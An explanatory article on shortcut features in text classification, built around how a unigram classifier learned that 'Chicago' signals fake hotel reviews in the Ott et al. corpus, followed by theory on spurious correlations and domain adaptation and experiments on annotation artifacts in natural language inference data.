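# Shortcut features and transferable cues in text classification

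## How a word-counting classifier learned that "Chicago" signals a fake review

Text classification means sorting texts by label, such as spam or not spam. Usually, a program learns the sorting rules from a collection of texts that are already labeled. A corpus is a collection of texts gathered in one way from one kind of source. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, called features, and searches for the way of combining them that best reproduces the labels. The simplest features are counts of single words, or unigrams. A unigram classifier uses only which words occur in a text and how often, so word order and grammar don't affect its output.

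Word-counting classifiers take little compute to train and are easy to inspect, and they often do very well on texts from the corpus they were trained on. But a word can predict a label because of how someone assembled the corpus rather than because of anything in the task itself. A clear example comes from a widely used corpus of hotel reviews.

### The reviews

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) set out to detect invented reviews written to sound authentic. Labelled examples were scarce because good fakes are hard to recognise, so the researchers paid people to write them. They posted 400 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers do small online tasks. There were 20 tasks for each of 20 popular Chicago hotels, and each accepted review earned one dollar. Each worker could write only one review.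 The task gave the hotel's name and website and asked the worker to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake customer review for a travel site. The review had to sound realistic and put the hotel in a good light. Workers were warned that they would not be paid for poor work, including plagiarism, very short reviews and reviews of the wrong hotel. On average, they took about eight minutes and wrote about 116 words.

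The truthful half came from TripAdvisor, a travel review site. Ott and colleagues collected all 6,977 reviews of the same 20 hotels. They discarded those that had fewer than five stars, were not in English, were under 150 characters or came from first-time authors, who seemed more likely to be spammers. They then drew 20 reviews per hotel from the remaining 2,124, matching the lengths to those of the fakes.

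The genuine and fake reviews are carefully matched. They cover the same hotels, are all positive, and have similar lengths, so a classifier gains nothing from recognising a particular hotel or a short text. Besides their truthfulness, the reviews still differ in who wrote them, the reward for writing them, and what was on the writer's screen. The paper includes a pair of reviews of the James hotel. The genuine one uses the name "The James" and then describes the service, rooms and location. The fake one begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel" and uses the word "Chicago" three times.

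### From words to a verdict

A unigram classifier represents each review as a vector, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Most entries are zero. Ott and colleagues scaled each vector to unit length, dividing every entry by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that long reviews would not outweigh short ones.

Many later studies first apply TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) weighting, which multiplies a word's count in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. This gives rare words more weight relative to common ones. In a corpus of 800 reviews, a word that occurs in 400 of them gets the factor log 2, about 0.7, while a word that occurs in only 8 gets log 100, about 4.6. The formula doesn't use the labels, though, so it doesn't stop a classifier from relying on a word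 that marks fakes in one corpus and nowhere else.

The main classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM). It learns one weight w for each feature, plus a constant b, and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the entries of the review's vector. A score above zero means truthful and a score below zero means deceptive. Training looks for weights that put the two groups of reviews on opposite sides of zero with as wide a gap as possible. The attraction of a linear model is that anyone can read the weights as evidence. A word with a large negative weight pushes every review that contains it toward "deceptive", whatever the rest of the sentence may be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chicago" has a weight of −2 and that a review consists of 100 different words, each used once. Every entry is then 0.1, and the one mention of the city lowers the score by 0.2.

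Ott and colleagues also tried two coarser kinds of feature. The first was part-of-speech features, which are counts of grammatical word classes such as nouns, verbs and pronouns. They thought an invented review might resemble imaginative writing and a real one informative writing, and earlier work had found that these genres differ in grammar. The second was counts of words in each category of LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. The 2007 version covers nearly 4,500 keywords in 80 categories, including family, leisure, space and positive emotion. Both kinds are abstracted features, which group many words or passages under one description.

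They measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, which meant splitting the corpus into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served once as the test. Each part contained all the reviews of four hotels, so a classifier was always tested on hotels that were absent from its training data. This is stricter than the common practice of splitting the reviews at random.

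| Features or judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unigrams | 88.4% |
| Unigrams and word pairs | 89.6% |
| Unigrams, word pairs and LIWC | 89.8% |
| LIWC alone | 76.8% |
| Part-of-speech features alone | 73.0% |
| Three student volunteers | 53.1%, 56.9%, 61.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The students judged only 160 of the 800 reviews, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the rest, but the gap is large. Two of the three students did not do significantly better than chance. All three tended to believe the reviews, and one marked fewer than 12% as deceptive. The word counts evidently contain information about the fakes that readers miss.

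The weights partly show what the classifiers learned. Ott and colleagues printed the fifteen features with the largest weights for each class in their most accurate model, which used LIWC and word pairs. The deceptive list starts with "chicago" and also includes "luxury", "hilton", "business", "vacation" and "husband". The truthful list includes "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" and the dollar sign. They did not print such a list for the plain unigram classifier, but Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained a unigram SVM on a later version of the corpus, twice the size, and "Chicago" was again a strong sign of a fake review. When they showed people the words that mattered to the classifier, many participants memorised them. One could not "find a rhyme or reason" for the labels.

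The grammar features may contain a trace of the same cue. Informative writing tends to use many nouns, so nouns should have pointed to truthful reviews, and on the whole they did. But singular proper nouns, the class that includes "Chicago" and "Hilton", pointed to fake ones.

### Why unseen hotels did not expose the problem

Because the corpus was split by hotel, a classifier that had merely memorised "james" would gain nothing from it when the test hotels were the Omni and the Talbott. The split doesn't stop a classifier from relying on "Chicago", because every test hotel was also in that city. The truthful reviews in both the training and test sets came from the same travel site, and the deceptive ones were bought through the same marketplace, for the same fee and with the same instructions. So 88.4% is a fair estimate of how the classifier would do on a twenty-first popular Chicago hotel,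 with fakes bought in the same way, but not of how it would do on hotels in Boston or on fakes obtained by other means.

The word "Chicago" could fail as a cue in two ways when the classifier is applied to hotels in other cities. Few people reviewing a New York hotel would mention Chicago, so the classifier would mostly lose its most heavily weighted cue and have to rely on the others. When the word did appear, it could mislead the classifier. Lai and colleagues point out that in a New York review, "Chicago" becomes a specific point of comparison. A guest who complains that the room was smaller than one in Chicago is giving the kind of concrete detail that suggests a real stay, but the classifier would count the word toward "deceptive".

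The comparison between kinds of feature has the same limit. Ott and colleagues concluded from LIWC's lower score that a universal set of keyword-based cues is not the best approach to detecting deception. That seems right for their corpus. But words like "chicago" and "hilton" may account for part of the 11.6-point lead that unigrams have over LIWC, and that part would disappear on reviews of other hotels in another city. Cross-validation within one corpus can't show how large that part is.

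### Two readings of the cue

The real and fake reviews covered the same hotels, so the hotels' location cannot explain why the fake reviews named the city more often. The difference must come from the writers or their circumstances.

One possibility, proposed by Lai and colleagues, is that people who imagine a visit mention the city, while real guests mention specific places in it. The classifier's other weights fit this explanation. Truthful reviews said more about floors, bathrooms and location, which Ott and colleagues connect with earlier findings that liars have trouble working spatial detail into their stories. Fake reviews said more about things outside the hotel, such as husbands and vacations. Work on memory suggests a mechanism. In *Been There, Done That*, Kronrod, Gordeliy and colleagues (2023) argue that people who write fictitious reviews have no episodic memory of the event,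 or memory of living through it, and must rely more on semantic memory, or general knowledge. A person can know which city a hotel is in without having been there. None of this is direct evidence about city names, but it makes the explanation believable.

The cue may instead come from how the fake reviews were commissioned. The workers had the hotel's name in front of them, and 17 of the 20 hotels have "Chicago" in their names, according to the file list of the *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4*, the released version of the data. A worker who copied the name would usually copy the city too. The workers were writing as marketing staff, who would naturally repeat the full name, and they could lose their dollar if the review seemed to be about the wrong hotel. "Hilton" seems to be on the deceptive list for the same reason, with workers copying a brand instead of a city. A guest posting on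 a hotel's own TripAdvisor page has less need to name the hotel or its city.

Some evidence suggests that the paid fakes are unusual in more than their use of "Chicago". In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) first repeated the original experiment with unigrams and got nearly the same accuracy, 87.8%. They then trained on the same 800 reviews and tested on reviews of the same 20 hotels from Yelp, another review site, counting as fake whatever Yelp's own filter had removed. Accuracy fell to 52.8%, and the classifier caught only 31% of the filtered reviews. Replacing the TripAdvisor reviews in the training data with unfiltered Yelp ones raised accuracy only to 54.5%, so the different source of truthful reviews explains little of the drop. Because the hotels were the same, a general habit of naming the city in fake reviews could in principle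 have carried over to Yelp.

The weak point is the labels, because Yelp's filter is a trade secret and a review it removes may not be fake. In *Fake opinion detection*, Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020) had more reliable labels because they used Amazon book reviews that press investigations had exposed as fake. They commissioned a matching set of fakes from crowd workers and found that the two kinds differed significantly, even when they concerned the same books. Neither comparison isolates the word "chicago", so neither settles what role it played. But both make it risky to assume that a pattern in fake reviews commissioned for research is a pattern of deception in general.

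The two explanations are compatible, since a person with no memories of a hotel and its full name on the screen might well use the name to fill the gap. But they lead to different predictions about other fakes. If writers name the city because they are inventing a stay, fakes about New York hotels should name New York, no matter who wrote them or why. If they name it because of the brief they were given, only fakes written from a similar brief should do so. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports that city names do predict fakes in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, but crowd workers wrote those fakes as well, so the finding fits either explanation. Commercial fakers presumably also get the hotel's name from a client, so even an effect of the brief might appear to some extent in their reviews.

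### Two claims about transfer

A distribution shift is any difference between the texts and labels a classifier was trained on and those it is later used on. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on held-out texts from the same corpus as the training texts, and every figure in the table above is an in-domain accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on texts from a different corpus, place or period, or on a different subject. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training corpus but not in other corpora for the same task. A transferable cue is a feature whose relation to the label keeps the same direction and roughly the same strength across corpora.

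The word "chicago" is a plausible shortcut feature. The description "names the city where the hotel stands" may be a transferable cue, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that. This contrast rests on two general claims. The first is that a classifier that relies on single words loses much of its accuracy when the texts change. The second is that abstracted features transfer better, whether they come from a dictionary, from grammar or from a sentence that describes a pattern. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, because a broader description can also fail in a new corpus, and some words may still work well there.

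## Theory: why training favours such words, and when abstraction should help

An invented example makes both claims easier to examine. Suppose that half the reviews in a corpus of Chicago hotel reviews are fake, and that "Chicago" occurs in 60% of the fake reviews and 30% of the truthful ones. Naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier (one that models how often each class of text contains each word), turns that ratio into a weight by taking its logarithm:

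weight of "Chicago" = ln(0.60 / 0.30) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

In this example, positive numbers point toward "fake". A review without the word gets ln(0.40 / 0.70), about −0.56, because the word's absence is mild evidence that a review is truthful. A rule that uses this word alone labels a review fake if it contains "Chicago" and truthful otherwise. The rule correctly labels 60% of the fakes and 70% of the truthful reviews, so its accuracy is 65%.

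If we apply the rule to Houston hotel reviews that never say "Chicago", half of them again fake, it labels every review truthful. Accuracy drops to 50%, and recall of fakes, the share of fakes that the rule catches, drops from 60% to zero.

Suppose the rule instead uses the abstracted feature "names the city where the hotel stands". In the Chicago corpus it picks out the same reviews as before, so in-domain accuracy is still 65%. If 60% of fakes and 30% of truthful reviews in the Houston corpus name Houston, accuracy there is also 65%. If the pattern reverses, with 30% of fakes and 60% of truthful reviews naming the city, the rule is right about 30% of the fakes and 40% of the truthful reviews, so accuracy falls to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

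### Three ways a cue can fail

The example shows two kinds of failure. The word "Chicago" is absent from the Houston reviews, and naming the city can become a sign of a truthful review instead of a fake one. A cue can also stay common but lose its relation to the label. If 45% of both fake and truthful Houston reviews name the city, the abstracted rule has 50% accuracy, the same as the rule that looks for "Chicago". Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because the abstracted rule flags 45% of the fake reviews and 45% of the truthful ones, while the "Chicago" rule flags none.

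The difference also matters for a classifier that uses thousands of words. If "Chicago" never occurs, every Houston review gets −0.56 for its absence. A review whose other words add up to 0.40 in favour of "fake" then ends at −0.16, and the classifier calls it truthful. Recall falls even though the other cues still work. Moving the threshold would repair much of this damage, but it can't repair a reversed cue, which pushes fake reviews towards "truthful" and truthful reviews towards "fake".

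Abstraction only solves the problem of learned words being missing from the new text. It gives the classifier features that do appear in reviews of Houston hotels, but whether those features still indicate fake reviews depends on how people write fake reviews of those hotels.

### What a single corpus can't reveal

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error over the pooled training texts. It gives weight to "Chicago" because doing so lowers that error. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that ERM exploits every correlation in the pooled texts, whether or not it would hold elsewhere.

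More data of the same kind can't show why a word is more common in fake reviews. In a corpus of Chicago reviews, for example, "Chicago" might appear in 60% of fakes and 30% of truthful reviews either because the fakers were inventing a stay or because their brief named the city. A million more reviews would only make those two percentages more precise.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that pooled data alone cannot show which cues are stable across sources. Their example mixes data from two sources in equal parts. In the pooled data, cue A agrees with the label 75% of the time and cue B 85% of the time. These figures could arise if cue A agrees 75% of the time in both sources, while cue B agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. They could also arise if cue B is stable at 85%, while cue A agrees 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. Every combination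 of cues and label is exactly as frequent in the pooled data under either process, so a method given only that data must get the stable cue wrong for at least one of them. Their general theorem shows that, for data from such mixed sources, a different process with different stable features could have produced the same distribution.

They also built both versions out of coloured handwritten digits, with shape and colour as the two cues. On test data where the unstable cue mostly pointed to the wrong label, ERM scored 80.1% when colour was the stable cue and 14.5% when shape was. Its accuracy on the training data was 86% in both cases, so training accuracy did not reveal the difference.

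The missing information has to come from either a record of which corpus each text came from or an assumption about how the texts were produced. Invariant risk minimisation uses the record. It is a training method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every corpus.

### Where false cues come from

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies such assumptions. It considers a property of a text that an analyst thinks should not affect the prediction, such as the sentiment of a review when the task is to predict how many readers found it helpful. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to the property if changing only that property never changes the prediction. An ordinary classifier often fails this test because the property and the label are correlated in the training data even though neither causes the other.

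Veitch and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In confounding, a common cause affects both the feature and the label. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes and also give more "helpful" votes, so positive reviews look more helpful. In selection, the method of collecting the corpus creates the association. If a corpus includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will seem to predict a high rating. Grunenwald and colleagues add a third origin, in which the label produces the feature, but how reliably it does so varies from one corpus to another.

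All three could be present in the real Chicago corpus. There is confounding because how the researchers obtained a review determined both its label and whether its writer had the hotel's full name on screen. There may also be selection, because they dropped first-time authors from the truthful half. If such authors name the city more often than others (a guess), the filter made "Chicago" look more typical of fakes than it is. And if inventing a stay itself leads people to name the city, the label generates the feature. Of the three, this is the most likely to carry over to Houston, though it could still fail there if fakers learn of the cue and start avoiding it.

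The right remedy also depends on how the association arose. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor must satisfy a different statistical condition depending on the direction of causation. If the label shapes the text, as genre shapes a film review, the predictor's output must be independent of the unwanted property among texts with the same label. If the text shapes the label, as with helpfulness votes, and the association comes from confounding, the output must be independent of the property across all texts. They trained BERT, a pretrained neural language model, with penalties that enforced one condition or the other. In one of their review tasks, the penalty for the wrong causal direction made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment.

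Their experiments also include a real case of reversal. They arranged the training data so that positive sentiment went with helpfulness in only 30% of reviews, then raised that share step by step in the test sets. At 80%, BERT without a penalty did worse than chance. With the right penalty it did much better, but lost some in-domain accuracy.

### Should any single word count?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler but radical criterion, which identifies false cues without a causal story. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic sentence, and the meaning depends on how the words combine. So they define a competency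 problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any one word, and they count every departure from this as an artefact of the data.

They then model how artefacts arise. Someone draws texts from an unbiased pool, and whenever a certain word turns up with the "wrong" label, throws the text back with probability r and draws again. Among the collected texts that contain the word, the favoured label then has a share of

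1 / (2 − r)

With no bias (r = 0) the share is one half. In the invented Chicago corpus, two thirds of the reviews containing "Chicago" are fake, which corresponds to r = 0.5, as if someone had thrown back half of the truthful reviews that used the word. The formula doesn't contain the size of the corpus, so collecting more texts in the same way never removes the artefact. It only makes it easier to detect. Their test statistic is

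z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of texts with the word and p is the favoured label's share of them. If the invented corpus has 800 reviews, 360 of them contain "Chicago" and z is 6.3. With 8,000 reviews it is 20.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to a large corpus for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another. Many more words failed than earlier studies had flagged, including common ones such as "for" and "to". When given only a single word as input, a trained model also gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words that failed the test badly than for words with low scores.

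Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this criterion conflates two properties. Eisenstein's toy language has sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", and its reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. Both "pizza" and "delicious" then predict a positive label, so the criterion doesn't distinguish them. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves a sentence's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also the fragile one, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine a population for whom "delicious" is an insult.

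A word can also affect the meaning of a review without predicting its label by itself. Suppose that half of all sentences contain a negation, equally often in positive and negative reviews. "Delicious" is then as common in complaints ("wasn't delicious") as in praise, and neither the adjective nor the negation alone predicts the label, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. The toy language meets the criterion of Gardner and colleagues only with this exact balance. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so real corpora will almost never meet the criterion.

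Eisenstein concludes that a false cue must be informative, but that being informative is far from enough to make a feature a false cue, and that only knowledge of the task can show which informative features are false cues. A rule of thumb links informativeness in one corpus to instability in others: when texts change, frequencies such as how often people praise pizza tend to change more than the meanings of words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the label partly depends on most suspect features in language tasks, so simply removing them would be a mistake.

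For fake reviews, Eisenstein's argument is the stronger one. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language understanding, and they accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who just wants accurate sentiment labels. Detecting deception is even further from language understanding. An honest review and an invented one can have the same wording and meaning, so understanding the text better may not help, and differences in frequency may be the only evidence. "Chicago" should therefore be judged by whether it remains frequent among fakes elsewhere.

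### A bound on error in a new corpus

The best-known theory of transfer puts the question in terms of error rates. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h, chosen from some family of classifiers using a source corpus S, and ask how badly it can do on a target corpus T. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

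The error on S is the only term that ordinary training tries to reduce.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two corpora differ with respect to this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the texts in each corpus, and d is twice the largest difference between those two shares that any pair can produce. Estimating d requires no class labels. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell which corpus a text came from, and the divergence is large if this is easy to do.

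The square-root term accounts for sampling error. It decreases with m, the number of unlabelled texts from each corpus, and increases with v, the VC dimension, which measures the family's flexibility.

The last term, λ, is the ideal joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If no classifier does well on both corpora, we can't expect training on one to produce a good classifier for the other. Measuring λ requires labels from the target corpus.

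The invented example shows how the terms interact. Leaving out sampling error, and allowing only rules that use the one cue, gives these values:

| Cue, and what happens in Houston | Error in Chicago | ½ d | λ | Bound | Actual error in Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago": absent | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| Names the city: habit carries over | 0.35 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
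| Names the city: no relation to label | 0.35 | 0 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Names the city: habit reverses | 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.65 |

These bounds are too high to be useful, since no error rate can exceed 1, but their individual terms show what abstraction changes. The 0.45 term arises because "Chicago" occurs in 45% of the Chicago reviews and none of the Houston ones. Abstraction reduces this term to zero, because 45% of reviews name the city in both places. The term is zero in all three of the lower rows, including the one where the classifier does worse than chance, and those rows differ only in λ. An abstracted feature can be equally common in two corpora whether or not it works in the second, so testing it there requires some labelled texts from that corpus.

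### What abstraction costs

Merging words into a description also loses information, which can raise λ. If the habit reverses in Houston, a unigram classifier trained on both cities can count "chicago" as a sign of a fake and "houston" as a sign of a truthful review, for a joint error of 0.85. Once both words are merged into "names the city", the classifier can no longer use that rule, and the best joint error rises to 1.00. If the habit carries over, λ is 0.70 with or without merging.

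In general, moving to a coarser set of features can lower the divergence but can never lower the ideal joint error, a result that *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) restates as "invariance hurts adaptability". So abstraction doesn't make any new rule possible. A unigram classifier could always have given "houston" the same weight as "chicago", but a corpus of Chicago reviews provides no evidence for doing so. The abstracted feature gives both words the same weight by assumption.

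Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an extreme case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The source texts are numbers between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half of that range. The target texts are numbers between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A single rule, "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", labels them all correctly. Shifting both sets onto the range from 0 to 1 makes the two corpora indistinguishable, but their labels are then opposite at every point, so any rule's errors on the two corpora add up to 1. The ideal joint error rises from 0 to 1, and a classifier that does better on the source does worse on the target.

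They also prove that perfect alignment is harmful whenever label proportions differ between the two corpora. Suppose half the training reviews are fake, as in many research corpora, but only 10% of reviews are fake on the site where the classifier will run. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any classifier must label the same share of reviews fake in both. Its error rates on the two corpora then add up to at least 0.4.

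Measurements on real text show the same trade-off. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, compared three sets of features for labelling words with their parts of speech, with training on financial news and testing on biomedical abstracts. The sets were about three million raw features, a random compression of these to 200 dimensions, and a compression that described each feature by how it co-occurred with words common in both fields.

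| Features | Training loss | Divergence (0 to 2) | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Compression by shared context | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Both compressions made text from the two fields look almost alike. The random compression also destroyed information the tagger needed, and its error was more than twice that of the raw features. The compression that used shared context did better than the raw features, but by only 3.7 points, so the raw features still worked fairly well even though they distinguished the two fields almost completely.

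In the later paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another. Error was higher when a linear classifier could more easily tell the two kinds of review apart. They could treat λ as negligible because a list of positive and negative words that works for both books and kitchenware very probably exists. Nobody has a comparable reason to believe in a universal list of lying words, so λ is the main worry for deception.

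### Only the features in use have to match

The divergence term counts even those differences between training and test data that are irrelevant to the task. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a classifier of cat and dog photographs whose training images all have a red pixel in the top left corner. If that pixel is yellow in every test image, the divergence can reach its maximum, yet nobody expects the classifier to fail.

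They prove a result with weaker conditions for sparse rules, which use at most k of the n available features. Such a rule carries over if the two corpora match on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use, however they differ on the rest. The number of training examples needed grows with k log n, because the learner has to find the right k features. This slightly favours short lists of descriptions over large vocabularies, since log n is 4.4 for a dictionary with 80 categories and 9.2 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

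The match must include the features that the learned rule uses, not only those that the true rule uses. Otherwise a classifier could rely on something that never varied in training, like the red pixel, and make errors when it changes. In a corpus of Chicago hotels, the city is such a constant.

This is the best theoretical case for abstracted features. A rule that uses a few descriptions, each about as common in Houston as in Chicago, should transfer even if the two corpora share few words. But the basic theorem assumes that one true rule holds in both corpora, which excludes reversal. When Aaronson and colleagues drop that assumption, the λ term reappears in the bound.

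### The pull of easy features

A unigram classifier relies on "Chicago" because the word lowers training error and the classifier has little else to work with. Neural networks can represent more complicated patterns, but they often fail to find better ones because of simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on whatever is easiest to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which networks had one simple feature and several complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features left performance perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

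Later work separates a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises evidence that both matter jointly. For a linear model with one false cue and one genuine feature that always matches the label, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a precise condition. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, favours the false cue when

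s × (2a − 1) > c

where a is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and s and c are the sizes of the cue and the genuine feature in the input. "Chicago" agrees with the label in 65% of the invented reviews, so 2a − 1 is 0.3, and the word would have to be more than 3.3 times as large as the genuine feature to win. At 95% agreement, 1.1 times would be enough.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a small neural network throughout training. The true label depends on two inputs together and on neither alone, just as sentiment in Eisenstein's balanced language depends on the combination of adjective and negation. A third input is a shortcut that nearly always agrees with the label. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide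 margin, so they barely change the network's weights, and the true pattern stays suppressed. Accuracy eventually approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on those that contradict it, even with enough data for the network to have learned the true pattern if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true pattern too, without forgetting the shortcut. A cue like "Chicago", which has exceptions in 35% of reviews, is well outside the theorem's range.

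*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more data helps by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus the number of training examples times the extra bits each example needs because the model's predictions are imperfect. In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per text, while a robust pattern takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.2. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 3,000 texts, and the robust pattern does after that. But the corpus may also have an elaborate set of quirks that takes 10,000 bits to describe and needs only 0.1 extra bits per text. Beyond 90,000 texts, relying on these quirks gives the shortest total, and the model becomes less robust again.

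Marty and colleagues tested this with digits that carried a simple cue (colour) and a complicated one (watermarks). The training set sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. They have not shown the same result for text, where many partly reliable cues overlap. The theory is compatible with Gardner and colleagues' point that more data doesn't remove an artefact. The false correlation remains in the corpus, and a larger corpus only makes it worthwhile to learn a better predictor, if one exists.

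Simplicity bias can sometimes help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms on images of digits with an added pixel that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, the algorithm with the stronger simplicity bias did better because the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, it did worse than the other algorithm.

This suggests that abstracted features have a benefit that the bound leaves out. Supplying "names the city" as an input makes it as available as any word, so the model doesn't have to discover it. But in the Chicago corpus that input is nearly a copy of "chicago", and training error doesn't favour either one. An ordinary linear SVM would split the weight between them, and only the half on "names the city" would still work in Houston. Getting the full benefit requires removing the city names as well as adding the abstracted feature.

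## Controlled experiments: removing, planting and editing words

Theory can explain why a classifier gives weight to a word like "Chicago", but measuring how much a real classifier depends on that word requires an experiment. Researchers have hidden part of the input to see how well the rest predicts the label, planted false cues of known strength, and edited texts to remove a cue without changing the correct label.

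### Hiding one of two sentences

In natural language inference, each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label depends on how the two relate. A hypothesis such as "The pets are sitting on a couch" has no correct label without its premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than guessing, unless the people who wrote the hypotheses used words that hint at the label.

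In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) removed the premises from two large corpora and classified the hypotheses alone. Crowd workers had written three hypotheses for each premise: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A classifier that counted words and word pairs reached 67.0% accuracy on the Stanford corpus, whose premises are photo captions, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the other corpus, which covers several genres, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

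The telltale words reflect the workers' habits. They wrote true sentences by replacing specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", and possible ones by adding details such as "tall" or "sad". For false sentences, they used "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost anything a person might be doing in a photo. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence about two dogs running through a field. Seeing the hotel's full name on their screens may similarly have led the fake reviewers to use it.

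Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test examples into those the word counter got right and those it got wrong, then tested three neural models that were given both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the models rely heavily on the giveaway words, though examples whose words point to the wrong label may also be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples wouldn't solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed from the corpus, the word becomes a false cue for the remaining labels, entailment and neutral.

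Language models leave stronger traces than people do. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the Stanford instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the Stanford training premises. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers on single words from the hypotheses. Their earlier paper, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, prints the accuracy of each classifier on each corpus:

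| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Stanford) | 64% | 67% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 2 | 49% | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 61% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 69% | 69% | 92% |

A classifier can predict many of the labels from very few words. Proebsting and Poliak picked the most informative words with a chi-squared test, which measures how far a word's distribution over the labels departs from chance, and trained classifiers on between one and 50 of them. With ten words, the classifiers exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three model-written corpora but barely beat always guessing the most common label on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, in over a fifth of its contradictions. BERT, given only the hypothesis, was more accurate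 still, scoring 86% to 96% on the model-written corpora and 72% on the human-written one.

Every classifier in the table also scores above chance (about 33%) on every other corpus, which complicates the idea that single words don't transfer. The classifier trained on people's sentences even does better on GPT-4's sentences than on people's own. The 50-word classifiers show the same pattern. If transfer to another corpus were the only test, "outdoors" might pass as a transferable cue for entailment. But all four corpora came from the same instructions and example sentences, so the shared collection method may explain the transfer. The same doubt applies to city names in fake reviews.

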